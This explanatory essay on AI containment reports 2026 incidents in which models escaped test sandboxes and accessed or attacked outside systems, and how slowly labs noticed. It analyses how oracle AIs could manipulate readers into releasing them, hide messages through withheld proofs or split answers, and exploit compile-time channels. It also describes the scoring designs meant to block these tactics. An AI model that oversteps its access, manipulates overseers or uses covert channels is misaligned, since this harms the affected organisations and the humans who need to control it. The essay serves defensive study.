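- **Anthropic, a fourth case.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another outside system in January because of the same sort of misconfiguration, and that the company has told everyone affected.
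- **The UK AI Security Institute.** This government body had deliberately allowed internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026); the institute no longer allows such access as standard.
- **Meta.** A misconfiguration gave a model access to the internet, and it attacked another company's infrastructure, as reported in August by TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*

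Only OpenAI's models broke through a barrier that the company had good technical reasons to believe was closed. In the other cases, the way out was already open, by mistake or by choice. Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It cites as evidence that the models were pursuing the task it had set them, not goals of their own, and had been told they had no internet access.

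#### How long it took to notice

A laboratory may believe its containment has never failed only because nobody has looked carefully. The first of Anthropic's original three incidents dates from April, but the company identified them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs were involved. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. The review also missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely, and found no other case as serious.

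OpenAI did not make full use of a warning it had. In late May, an internal team saw a model getting internet access against the rules, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This supports Turchin's view that monitoring deserves more weight than the barrier, though the estimate is the company's own and was made with hindsight.

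OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company is also redesigning its networks so that one successful break-in does not give access to the internet. Both changes follow principles in the 2017 guidelines. Nathaniel Jones of the security firm Darktrace similarly told TechRadar that the surrounding infrastructure should enforce limits instead of relying on the model to respect them. Thirty minutes is quick for a person but may be slow for containment, and OpenAI aims to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

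#### What the models believed

In Anthropic's three original cases, the instructions described the environment as a simulation, so the models at first took real companies for part of the exercise. As evidence to the contrary appeared, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same, but then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

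Chalmers worried about the reverse problem, that an AI in a simulated world might discover the real one outside. These models were in contact with the real world but thought it was simulated, which removed a reason for restraint. Telling a system that its actions have no consequences is therefore a risky form of containment, because if the barrier has a hole, the system may do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

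Anthropic later replayed the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions much less often, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". Each time, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. The replay therefore gives little evidence about what they would do if they believed the target was real.

### What ordinary test sandboxes can and cannot show

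In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models go outside a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Because these figures measure how inclined a model is to use an existing way out, rather than how strong a sandbox is, the improvement is better evidence of progress in alignment than in containment.

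A rate of 3.1% is also too high to rely on the model's restraint alone. If a laboratory put such a model through 100 independent scenarios like these, the chance of at least one excursion would be 1 − 0.969^100, or about 96%. But Anthropic chose the scenarios to tempt the model, and a pure question-answerer in a sound container should meet few of them.

The models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The true rate of excursions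 could be higher than 3.1% if the model behaves well when it thinks people are watching, or lower if, like the models in the replay, it oversteps its limits because it thinks nothing is real.

People learn more about a sandbox from tests in which a model tries and fails to escape, but the results go out of date quickly. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, records that in outside testing the model failed to find a new way through a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The same model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert more than ten hours. Those results were from April, and by July OpenAI's models had escaped a sandbox through previously unknown flaws. A partner testing the later Mythos 5.1 also saw it use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated a low-severity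 incident.

All of these sandboxes were light containment as the 2017 guidelines define it. They ran on shared computers, connected to other services, and let a model work for hours or days with software tools. A container built for the laboratory's oracle could do without nearly all of that. It could have its own building and no outside connection, run verified software with one kind of output, and release a ten-bit answer at a fixed time. None of the 2026 cases involved such a container, so they do not show whether a leading model could escape from it.

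The evidence about the models also comes from a specific setting, in which developers had told them to break into things. OpenAI found afterwards that its production instructions and controls could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym. An oracle that receives one chemistry question at a time has less reason to attack its container, unless it has goals of its own. The models' ability is harder to dismiss than their inclination to escape, because some of them found flaws that the people guarding them had missed.

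The human errors are the most relevant to a high-security container. Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about whether a connection existed, and a warning at OpenAI did not reach the people who needed it. Concrete walls do not prevent such mistakes, but a purpose-built container can make them less likely by having fewer connections to misunderstand. Its builders can also test for them by deliberately leaving a route open and measuring how long the staff take to find it.

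## Questions designed so that manipulation does not pay

If the laboratory's container holds, the oracle can affect the world only through its answers, but it could still choose an answer for its effect on the people who read it. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs meant to remove its reason to do so. Neither requires the staff to recognise a manipulative answer.

These question designs start from the pessimistic assumption that at least one answer the oracle could print would persuade its readers to let it out, and that the oracle can find it. Once out, the oracle could seize the machine that awards its marks and give itself the highest possible score. So if the staff read each answer before marking it, the answer that gets the oracle released is the best answer to every question for an oracle that maximizes only its marks. More training doesn't help, because a more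 capable oracle is more likely to find that answer.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. People could use it to forecast a quantity *F* that they can measure later, such as a company's profit.

1. The oracle chooses its answer, *o*, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event, *E*, takes place.
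3. If it does, software hides the answer from everyone. Once *F* is known, a program compares it with the answer and awards a score, *S*(*F*, *o*).
4. If it does not, people read the answer and use it, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens next.

The reward is therefore

*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ₑ is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score has to come from a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters who cannot influence the outcome expect their best score when they report what they really believe. For a forecast of an average, minus the squared error will do. Writing 𝔼 for an average and P(*E*) for the chance of erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

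−P(*E*) × 𝔼[(*F* − *o*)² | *E*] = −P(*E*) × [Var(*F* | *E*) + (𝔼(*F* | *E*) − *o*)²].

The oracle cannot change P(*E*), because a device outside its reach makes the draw. It can't change the variance either, because when *E* occurs, *F* unfolds without anyone having seen the answer. It controls only the last term, which is zero when *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*), so its best answer is the average outcome in the cases where nobody reads the answer. An answer meant to persuade someone to release the oracle works only if someone reads it, and the oracle earns no reward in those cases. In the erased cases, such an answer lowers the oracle's score because it is a wrong forecast.

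*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out which things a system gains by influencing. It concludes that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, "it lacks the ability" to do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion. Its diagram shows the world where people read the answer beside the world where they don't, and nothing that happens in the first affects the reward.

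The drawback is that the counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody read it. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If people do see one, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 0.7 times 6 plus 0.6 times the forecast. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and once that is published, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The prediction is off by 1.8, but the oracle didn't choose it to influence the profit. A forecaster scored on published answers would instead solve *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x* and predict 10.5, which would be exactly right, partly because publishing it affected the profit. If a published forecast of zero profit would bankrupt the company, that forecast could earn a perfect score too.

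Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world", since anyone who reads it knows that its premise is false. This is a serious problem for a forecast of share prices. It matters much less for the laboratory's drug, because a molecule's effect on a liver cell doesn't depend on who has read about it. A warning should describe what would happen if nobody read it, so that readers can prevent it. For example, if the oracle forecasts that a valve would fail in March, the staff can replace it in February.

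Erasure also slows the oracle's learning. If it happens once in 100 questions, the staff lose only 1% of the answers, but the oracle gets only 100 scored examples from 10,000 questions. The erased answers must also stay hidden until somebody has measured the outcome, which could take years for a drug.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to keep a forecaster honest only if the forecast can't affect the outcome, so the simpler approach of publishing every forecast and relying on such a rule may not work. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that can affect the outcome.

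Suppose the laboratory asks how likely a regulator is to approve its drug. A published forecast of 80% would be exactly right, but every ten points added to the forecast raise the true chance by two points, because confident forecasts attract money for better trials. The quadratic rule, a common proper scoring rule, gives a score of twice the probability that the forecaster assigned to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. An honest forecast of 80% scores 0.68 on average. A forecast of 90% raises the true chance to only 82%, yet it scores 0.692 on average despite being wrong. The rule gives higher average scores when events are easier to predict, so the forecaster can gain by making the event more certain, even if the forecast becomes less accurate.

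Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never the honest one. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart. For yes-or-no questions, people can design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like, but these rules make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might forecast badly over much of the range. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no forecasts, in a model where people can audit the expert.

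Requiring honest forecasts would not prevent manipulation, because several forecasts may be self-fulfilling. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if announced. Under the quadratic rule, these three honest forecasts have expected scores of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. A forecaster restricted to honest answers would avoid 60% but have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though announcing 90% would probably ruin the bank.

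One remedy is to train the forecaster as though its forecast had no effect. The trainers observe what followed the last forecast, adjust the next one to match, and repeat. In the company example, the forecasts would run 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53, approaching 10.5. The process ends at a self-fulfilling forecast. If there are several, the starting point determines which one it reaches, so the forecaster doesn't choose among them to improve its score. Bengio and colleagues similarly keep the effects of published answers out of their Predictor's training.

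Heitzig proposes letting answers influence people, since that is why people ask, but removing the oracle's choice of answer. The oracle reports a range instead of a number, and a fixed rule determines the range. Roughly, the rule starts with what would happen if the oracle declined to answer. It adds what would happen if the oracle announced that result, and repeats this step for each new result until no more appear. For the company this gives "between 6 and 10.5", provided people react to a range no more extremely than to the figures inside it. The lower end is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the upper end is the self-fulfilling one.

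The range is safer than a chosen number but less informative, and it can leave out possibilities. Heitzig imagines a founder asking how likely a startup is to succeed. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be self-fulfilling, and giving no answer would lead to a 40% chance of success. The smallest suitable range includes 10% but neither of the optimistic values. An alternative rule, which requires the range to include all three, gives 10% to 90%, from which the founder learns very little. Both rules also need good estimates of how people would react to answers that nobody has announced, and no observations exist to check those estimates.

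#### When the forecast decides what people do

The incentive to steer is harder to remove when people use forecasts to choose between actions. Suppose the laboratory can run only one of two trials. Trial A has a 50% chance of success and trial B has a 25% chance. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome of the trial that is run. If the oracle tells the truth, the staff run trial A and the oracle's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it claims that trial A has only a 20% chance, the staff run trial B and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56, because trial B is more predictable. The staff don't catch the lie, because they never run trial A.

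*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes these numbers from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem with a single forecaster. Hudson's solution uses at least two. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so a more predictable trial raises all the accuracy scores equally and no forecaster gains from it. The staff take the most favourable forecast for each trial and run the trial that looks best. If one forecaster understates trial A, another can tell the truth about it, get trial A chosen and outscore the first.

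The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each pursues only its own score. In a toy environment, training on the competitive score prevented models from learning to manipulate. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster than training that only took away the reward for it. This is encouraging evidence that the score can shape what a small model learns, but the environment contained nothing like a gatekeeper who could be persuaded.

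### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read the answer that earns the reward. It protects them by making the oracle choose from a fixed list, *L*, so the oracle can't give the release answer unless it is on the list. A five-bit list holds up to 32 answers, and the staff can examine each one before asking a question.

For example, an investor gives the oracle a list of shares and asks which will do best over the coming week. At the end of the week the investor ranks them. If the oracle's choice came in at rank *r*, its reward is

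*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of answers on the list. With 11 shares, choosing the best earns 1, choosing the sixth earns 0.5 and choosing the last earns 0. The investor need not explain the formula. A capable oracle could work out what the marks will reward, which allows questions whose answers people can judge only when they see the results.

The oracle must receive its full reward for each question before anyone asks the next, and it must give no weight to anything that happens afterward. Otherwise it could accept a low reward on one question in order to give an answer that makes a later question easier. Armstrong and O'Rorke call such a self-contained question an episode, and their counterfactual oracle also needs episodes.

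People read the answer, so it can still be self-fulfilling. For example, naming a share may raise its price. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing is still the best after the oracle gives it. "Which of these 32 molecules binds most strongly to the enzyme?" has this property, but "Which of these 32 companies will investors prefer next month?" probably doesn't. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely event likely just by naming it.

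The laboratory can ask more kinds of questions if it compares the oracle's answer with a random alternative. For example, if it has money for two of a thousand projects, it can fund the oracle's pick and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. The staff don't need a formula for success, but they have to judge both projects fairly, and it helps if they don't know which one the oracle picked.

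### What people thought of asking

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either kind of oracle. The announcement, *Contest*, acknowledged that making these oracles safe meant people could no longer ask them whatever they liked or discuss what a question meant. The entries therefore give some idea of how much useful work the oracles can still do.

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, the best uses of a counterfactual oracle had it predict what people would have achieved by themselves. Wei Dai won $350 for suggestions of this kind. One was to have the oracle predict the highest-rated posts on an alignment research forum over some future period, assuming nobody saw the prediction. In an erasure event, a program would compare the prediction with the posts people wrote. The laboratory could similarly ask for the report its own staff would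 write after a year's work on the disease. The staff would have to do that work if an erasure event happened, but otherwise they would have the report today.

Wei Dai also shared the $350 prize for a low-bandwidth question, with an idea for predicting crime. The other winner, who posted as William_S, suggested that staff could list possible objections to a plan for building an aligned AI and ask the oracle to choose the one most worth investigating. They would investigate that objection and a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. This suits a narrow channel because a few bits can direct months of work and the staff do all the reasoning themselves.

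The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to an entrant who found a flaw in the counterfactual oracle, which predicts what happens in the world where nobody reads its answer. Suppose that in this world somebody builds a hostile AI during the year, and that it writes the staff's report. An oracle that works perfectly will predict that report, and in the real world the staff will read it. The oracle will have delivered a message from a system that would manipulate them, even though it hasn't manipulated anyone itself. If oracles' forecasts overlap in time, the report may contain another oracle's prediction for the year after, and so on, so messages could travel back from decades ahead, which the entrant compared to a chain of people passing buckets.

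After an exchange with another participant, the entrant proposed breaking the chain by having nobody use an oracle for a set period after an erasure event, equal to the number of days the forecast covered. The entrant thought this a big improvement, though it doesn't stop a hostile AI that arises within the period of a single forecast. Such an AI would also have to think it worth spending effort on a message that matters only in a world other than its own. Forecasts are therefore safer when they are short-range and cover subjects on which no other AI will have written. For example, asking for a molecule's measured binding strength is safer than asking for a year's worth of human prose.

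Questions with a short list of possible answers have a milder form of the flaw. Suppose people ask an oracle which of several plans will have the best consequences, and one plan would prevent a hostile AI from taking over. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the highest score after winning, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different plan. Its choice can therefore cause harm even though every answer on the list looks harmless.

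### A sealed room with one door

Limiting an AI to a short list of answers rules out conversation, and a counterfactual oracle must answer without feedback from its readers. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that allows free discussion. A human operator sits with the AI's computer in a sealed room. The AI puts text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and the AI receives zero reward for every remaining step of the episode.

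The AI chooses its words to maximise its marks in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its marks are final, so gaining power there can't raise them. This is the kind of myopic system hoped for in the LessWrong essay on boxed AI, and Cohen and colleagues give a full mathematical definition of one.

This argument has a gap. The AI has to learn how the world works, and what it has seen may fit both the theory that its reward is the mark the operator types and the theory that its reward is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. Past experience can't show which theory is right, because nobody has tampered with the memory before. If the AI believes the second theory, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that later tampers with the memory.

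Cohen and colleagues propose making the AI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which the outside world stands still until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks how the AI's words change events outside and how those events change its reward. Each additional unit of memory multiplies a theory's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs 20 more units than another starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. They prove that if the dangerous theories do need more memory, the probability that the AI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

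"Eventually" is a large qualification, because the laboratory also has to be safe at the beginning. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI will learn that an open door means no more marks long before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything there. This is plausible for an AI that starts with no knowledge, but a model trained on human writing knows a great deal about the outside world before its first episode. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, which supports the general idea but doesn't test the specific comparison on which the proof relies.

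A human mentor sometimes takes over and chooses the AI's actions. This happens less and less often, and in the long run the AI earns marks at least as well as the mentor would have. Cohen and colleagues expect the AI to do far better than the mentor but don't prove that it will. The algorithm is completely impractical because it has to consider models of the entire world, but they hope a future system could borrow the design.

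The AI also gains by persuading the operator that an answer is good, whether or not it is. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this failure by trial and error. If a solution proves faulty, a better-informed team can return and ask for the strongest argument against the next one. But when the laboratory's operator leaves the room with a drug design, the AI's marks depend on how the design looked before anybody tried it. The AI has no reason to care whether the drug poisons patients. It could even threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high mark now. Cohen and colleagues reply that an operator who hears a threat can do nothing after leaving. That works against an open threat, but not against a mistake that nobody in the room noticed.

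### Several oracles together

A laboratory that needs more than 32 possible answers might use more than one oracle, but this can be unsafe. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rorke, people believe that any five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, is safe. They need to choose from 1,024 answers, which takes ten bits, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is harmless alone, but together they can form any ten-bit message, including one that gets both oracles released. The oracles can produce that message without contacting each other if both can work out what it is.

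The staff can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they run the second oracle. This works only if the first half of the question has its own correct answer. If the 1,024 possibilities are molecules in 32 chemical families, the staff could ask which family is the most promising, test a sample from each, and only then ask about the members of the winning family. If the first five bits mean nothing without the other five, the staff should not split the question.

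One oracle may also influence another when people nest their questions. In an entry to Armstrong's contest, Evan Hubinger suggested that after an erasure event, a person should answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program should compare the person's answer with the hidden one. Another participant worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions in ways that made the person's final answer easiest to predict. An oracle that cares only about the current question might still do this, because the smaller answers help determine what counts as correct.

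Bostrom wanted to use several oracles to check one another, on the assumption that lies are harder to coordinate than the truth. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a version that doesn't require anyone to recognise a lie. It uses *k* models and assumes that at least *s* are safe, without knowing which. An algorithm picks a model at random and has it propose an answer. It then checks how likely each of the *k* models was to give that answer, and accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all *k*. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after *R* rejections it returns no answer.

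Suppose two honest models would each recommend molecule A or molecule B with equal probability, and a third would always recommend a slow poison. With *s* = 2, the two lowest probabilities for the poison are both zero, so the algorithm never accepts it. The two lowest probabilities for A are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. All three probabilities for A average about 0.33, so the algorithm accepts A three times out of four when it comes up. The same is true of B. Each round has a 50% chance of producing an answer, so the chance of no answer after five rounds is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

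In general, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. The method also limits a message hidden in an answer to log₂(*R* + 1) bits, about 2.6 when *R* is 5. These limits apply to each question separately, so leaks can add up over many questions. If all the models share a dangerous flaw, their agreement gives no protection. Even safe models often word long answers so differently that the answers barely overlap, and then the algorithm nearly always returns nothing. The algorithm therefore suits a choice between named molecules much better than an essay. It also discards a brilliant answer that only one model would have found, which may be the answer the laboratory built its oracle to get.

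### Whether the oracle pursues the reward

The mathematics of these designs shows what a system would do if it maximised a particular reward, but not that training would produce such a system. A participant in Armstrong's contest asked instead for an argument that a suitable model exists and that training will find it.

A counterfactual oracle gets zero reward whenever people read its answer, so even a small error in its goals can make manipulation worthwhile. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, answers are erased unread 1% of the time, and a manipulative answer would score 0.5 less than an honest one. Manipulation then lowers the oracle's expected reward by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the oracle's goals also give slight weight to what its readers do, it gains from manipulation when the manipulative answer is worth more than about 0.005 to it each time somebody reads it. If answers are erased half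 the time, that threshold rises to 0.5. The design can then tolerate stray goals about 100 times stronger, but the staff lose half of their answers.

The calculation also assumes that the oracle can't tell whether people will read its answer. If the staff never erase the answers to urgent questions, an oracle that recognises urgency can infer that those answers will earn no reward. Its reward then gives it no reason to be accurate or honest, and any other preference it has will determine what it says.

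Some evidence suggests that training makes models pursue rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks, and other copies on documents stating that it rewarded honesty. They then set a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Among copies of a late version, those trained on the documents about finishing tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, and those trained on the documents about honesty broke it 9% of the time. The gap was smaller for an earlier version, at 40% and 24%.

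Developers usually regard this as a fault, but a counterfactual oracle needs something like it, in a very pure form. The late version's sensitivity to the grader makes the assumption more believable than it would be for a model that ignored rewards. But Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, such as by avoiding retraining. A model of the second kind could give excellent answers throughout training and later advance its other goal through an answer that people read. The test also doesn't measure whether a model cares only about the present question, which every design based on episodes requires.

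Training on unread answers never rewards the model for successfully manipulating a reader, but it also doesn't penalise the model for how its answers would affect one. Hudson points out that a model trained entirely on historical data might start choosing forecasts for their effects once it infers that it can influence the outcome. If the automatic scorer is a trained model that judges how similar two texts are, the oracle may also find an answer that wrongly gets a high score. The staff would not catch the error because they have agreed not to read the answers.

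These designs therefore still depend on training the system to have one narrow aim, though they spare people from having to give it good values. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this dependence explicit. In its version of the counterfactual oracle, erasure events happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so staff can read every real answer, but this requires building the desired motive into the system itself. Cohen and colleagues likewise specify both what their AI maximises and which theories it prefers.

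If training fails to produce that aim, the low-bandwidth oracle keeps most of its protection because it can still choose only from 32 answers that the staff have examined, while a counterfactual oracle that writes free text loses almost all of its protection. The staff can combine the two designs by applying erasure to an oracle that answers from a short list. They would give up little in the case of the laboratory's drug, because a few bits are enough to name a molecule.

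## Answers that a computer can check

In an imagined dialogue about oracles, Alice and Bob argue about how tightly people would have to restrict one to make it safe. Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. As Bob keeps finding problems, she moves it to a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, then wraps it in three layers of simulation, then cuts its answers to a few bits sent at fixed times. Bob objects that the AI might still send radio signals, and that even a few bits of advice about which of two policies to choose could steer the world towards a hostile AI. In Alice's last proposal, people choose the theorems in advance and the AI writes only proofs of them. Each proof goes to a checker that outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, and thermite then destroys the checker.

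The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle is named after the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough to derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. Bob agrees that the design might work, but he thinks it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would get in two centuries. Bob answers that researchers in his field, the theory of safe AI, spend most of their time working out which theorems they want, so the oracle would have put them ahead by a month at most. When Alice offers to let it suggest theorems too, Bob objects that this would reopen a wide channel through which the AI could slip a hidden flaw into the design of future systems.

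Bob is asking whether the oracle could remove the danger from AI. A laboratory that only wants its theorem proved can set a lower standard, and Alice's oracle is attractive by that standard.

### What a single bit can still carry

An oracle can answer an ordinary yes-or-no question falsely in either direction. If it must submit a proof to a proof checker instead, it cannot get a false theorem accepted, because a false theorem has no valid proof. If the checker returns 1, the staff therefore know that the theorem is true, but a 0 may mean only that the oracle found no proof or chose to withhold it.

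This leaves the oracle some influence. Suppose the laboratory asks for 20 proofs and the oracle can find all of them. By choosing which ones to hand over, it can produce any of 2^20 patterns, about a million, so it can send a 20-bit message even though every result is true. It can also steer what people do. Suppose the staff have 1,000 designs for a chemical reactor's controller and ask for a proof that each one keeps the temperature below a limit. All of them do, but design 417 has a fault that the theorem doesn't cover. If the oracle proves the theorem only for design 417, the staff will probably build that one.

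The staff can choose one design before they ask, or have the checker release a 1 only if the oracle proves all 20 theorems. They could also ask for a proof or a disproof, so that a refusal stands out. But Kurt Gödel showed that some mathematical statements have neither, so silence never proves that the oracle is holding something back. The proofs should stay inside the container, because a valid proof can include unnecessary steps that spell out a message.

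Some true statements may have no proof short enough to write down. Many of these can instead be checked with an interactive proof, in which the checker tests the prover's claim by asking questions based on random choices. For example, suppose the oracle claims that two networks of 1,000 points are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the oracle which one it was. If the networks are different, a capable enough oracle can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the oracle can only guess and is right half the time. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is 0.5^20, or less than one in a million.

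In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that exchanges like this can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, they can settle which player can force a win in many board games of limited length, even though a written proof might have to cover an astronomical number of replies. A program can ask all the questions, so the staff still receive only one bit.

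The method also has limits. In the network example, the oracle can cheat in every round if it learns the checker's secret choices through a side channel. Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, so a real AI may be unable to produce the required replies even when its claim is true. The AI can also always fail on purpose, and so send the same kind of message as it could by withholding a written proof.

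### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Alice's example has since become a real case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, with a four-page note and no full paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no explanatory comments. Maier adds that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length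 at about 60,000 pages.

The release was therefore an unusually direct test of whether people can check a result without trusting its author or understanding the argument. Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on a blog about Lean, had listed four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four.

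#### Is it the right statement?

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem as well as its proof, and the checker cannot check whether the statement expresses what people meant. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and the power *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. This mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous to make a statement too easy by mistake, because a proof of the easier statement will pass the check.

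For the Riemann hypothesis, people had written the statement before the proof existed. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described the work behind it. In words, the statement is:

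For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are known zeros of the zeta function. The point 1 needs an exception because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A specialist can check this in a few minutes, provided the zeta function is defined correctly. Experts in number theory and Lean had vetted the definitions.

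Other theorems are much harder to check at this stage. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of those 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The company Axiom announced a proof of another famous result, the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

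#### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles source files, it turns them into proofs that its checker can examine. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Compiling can require expensive equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

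Compiling is also the step that matters most for containment, because Lean source code can run programs while it compiles. Buzzard worked in a sandbox because code from an AI could in theory delete all his files. If a computer outside the laboratory compiles millions of lines of source code from the oracle, the oracle has a very wide output channel, even if people only want a one-bit answer. A provability oracle should therefore supply a finished proof that the checker reads as data and never runs.

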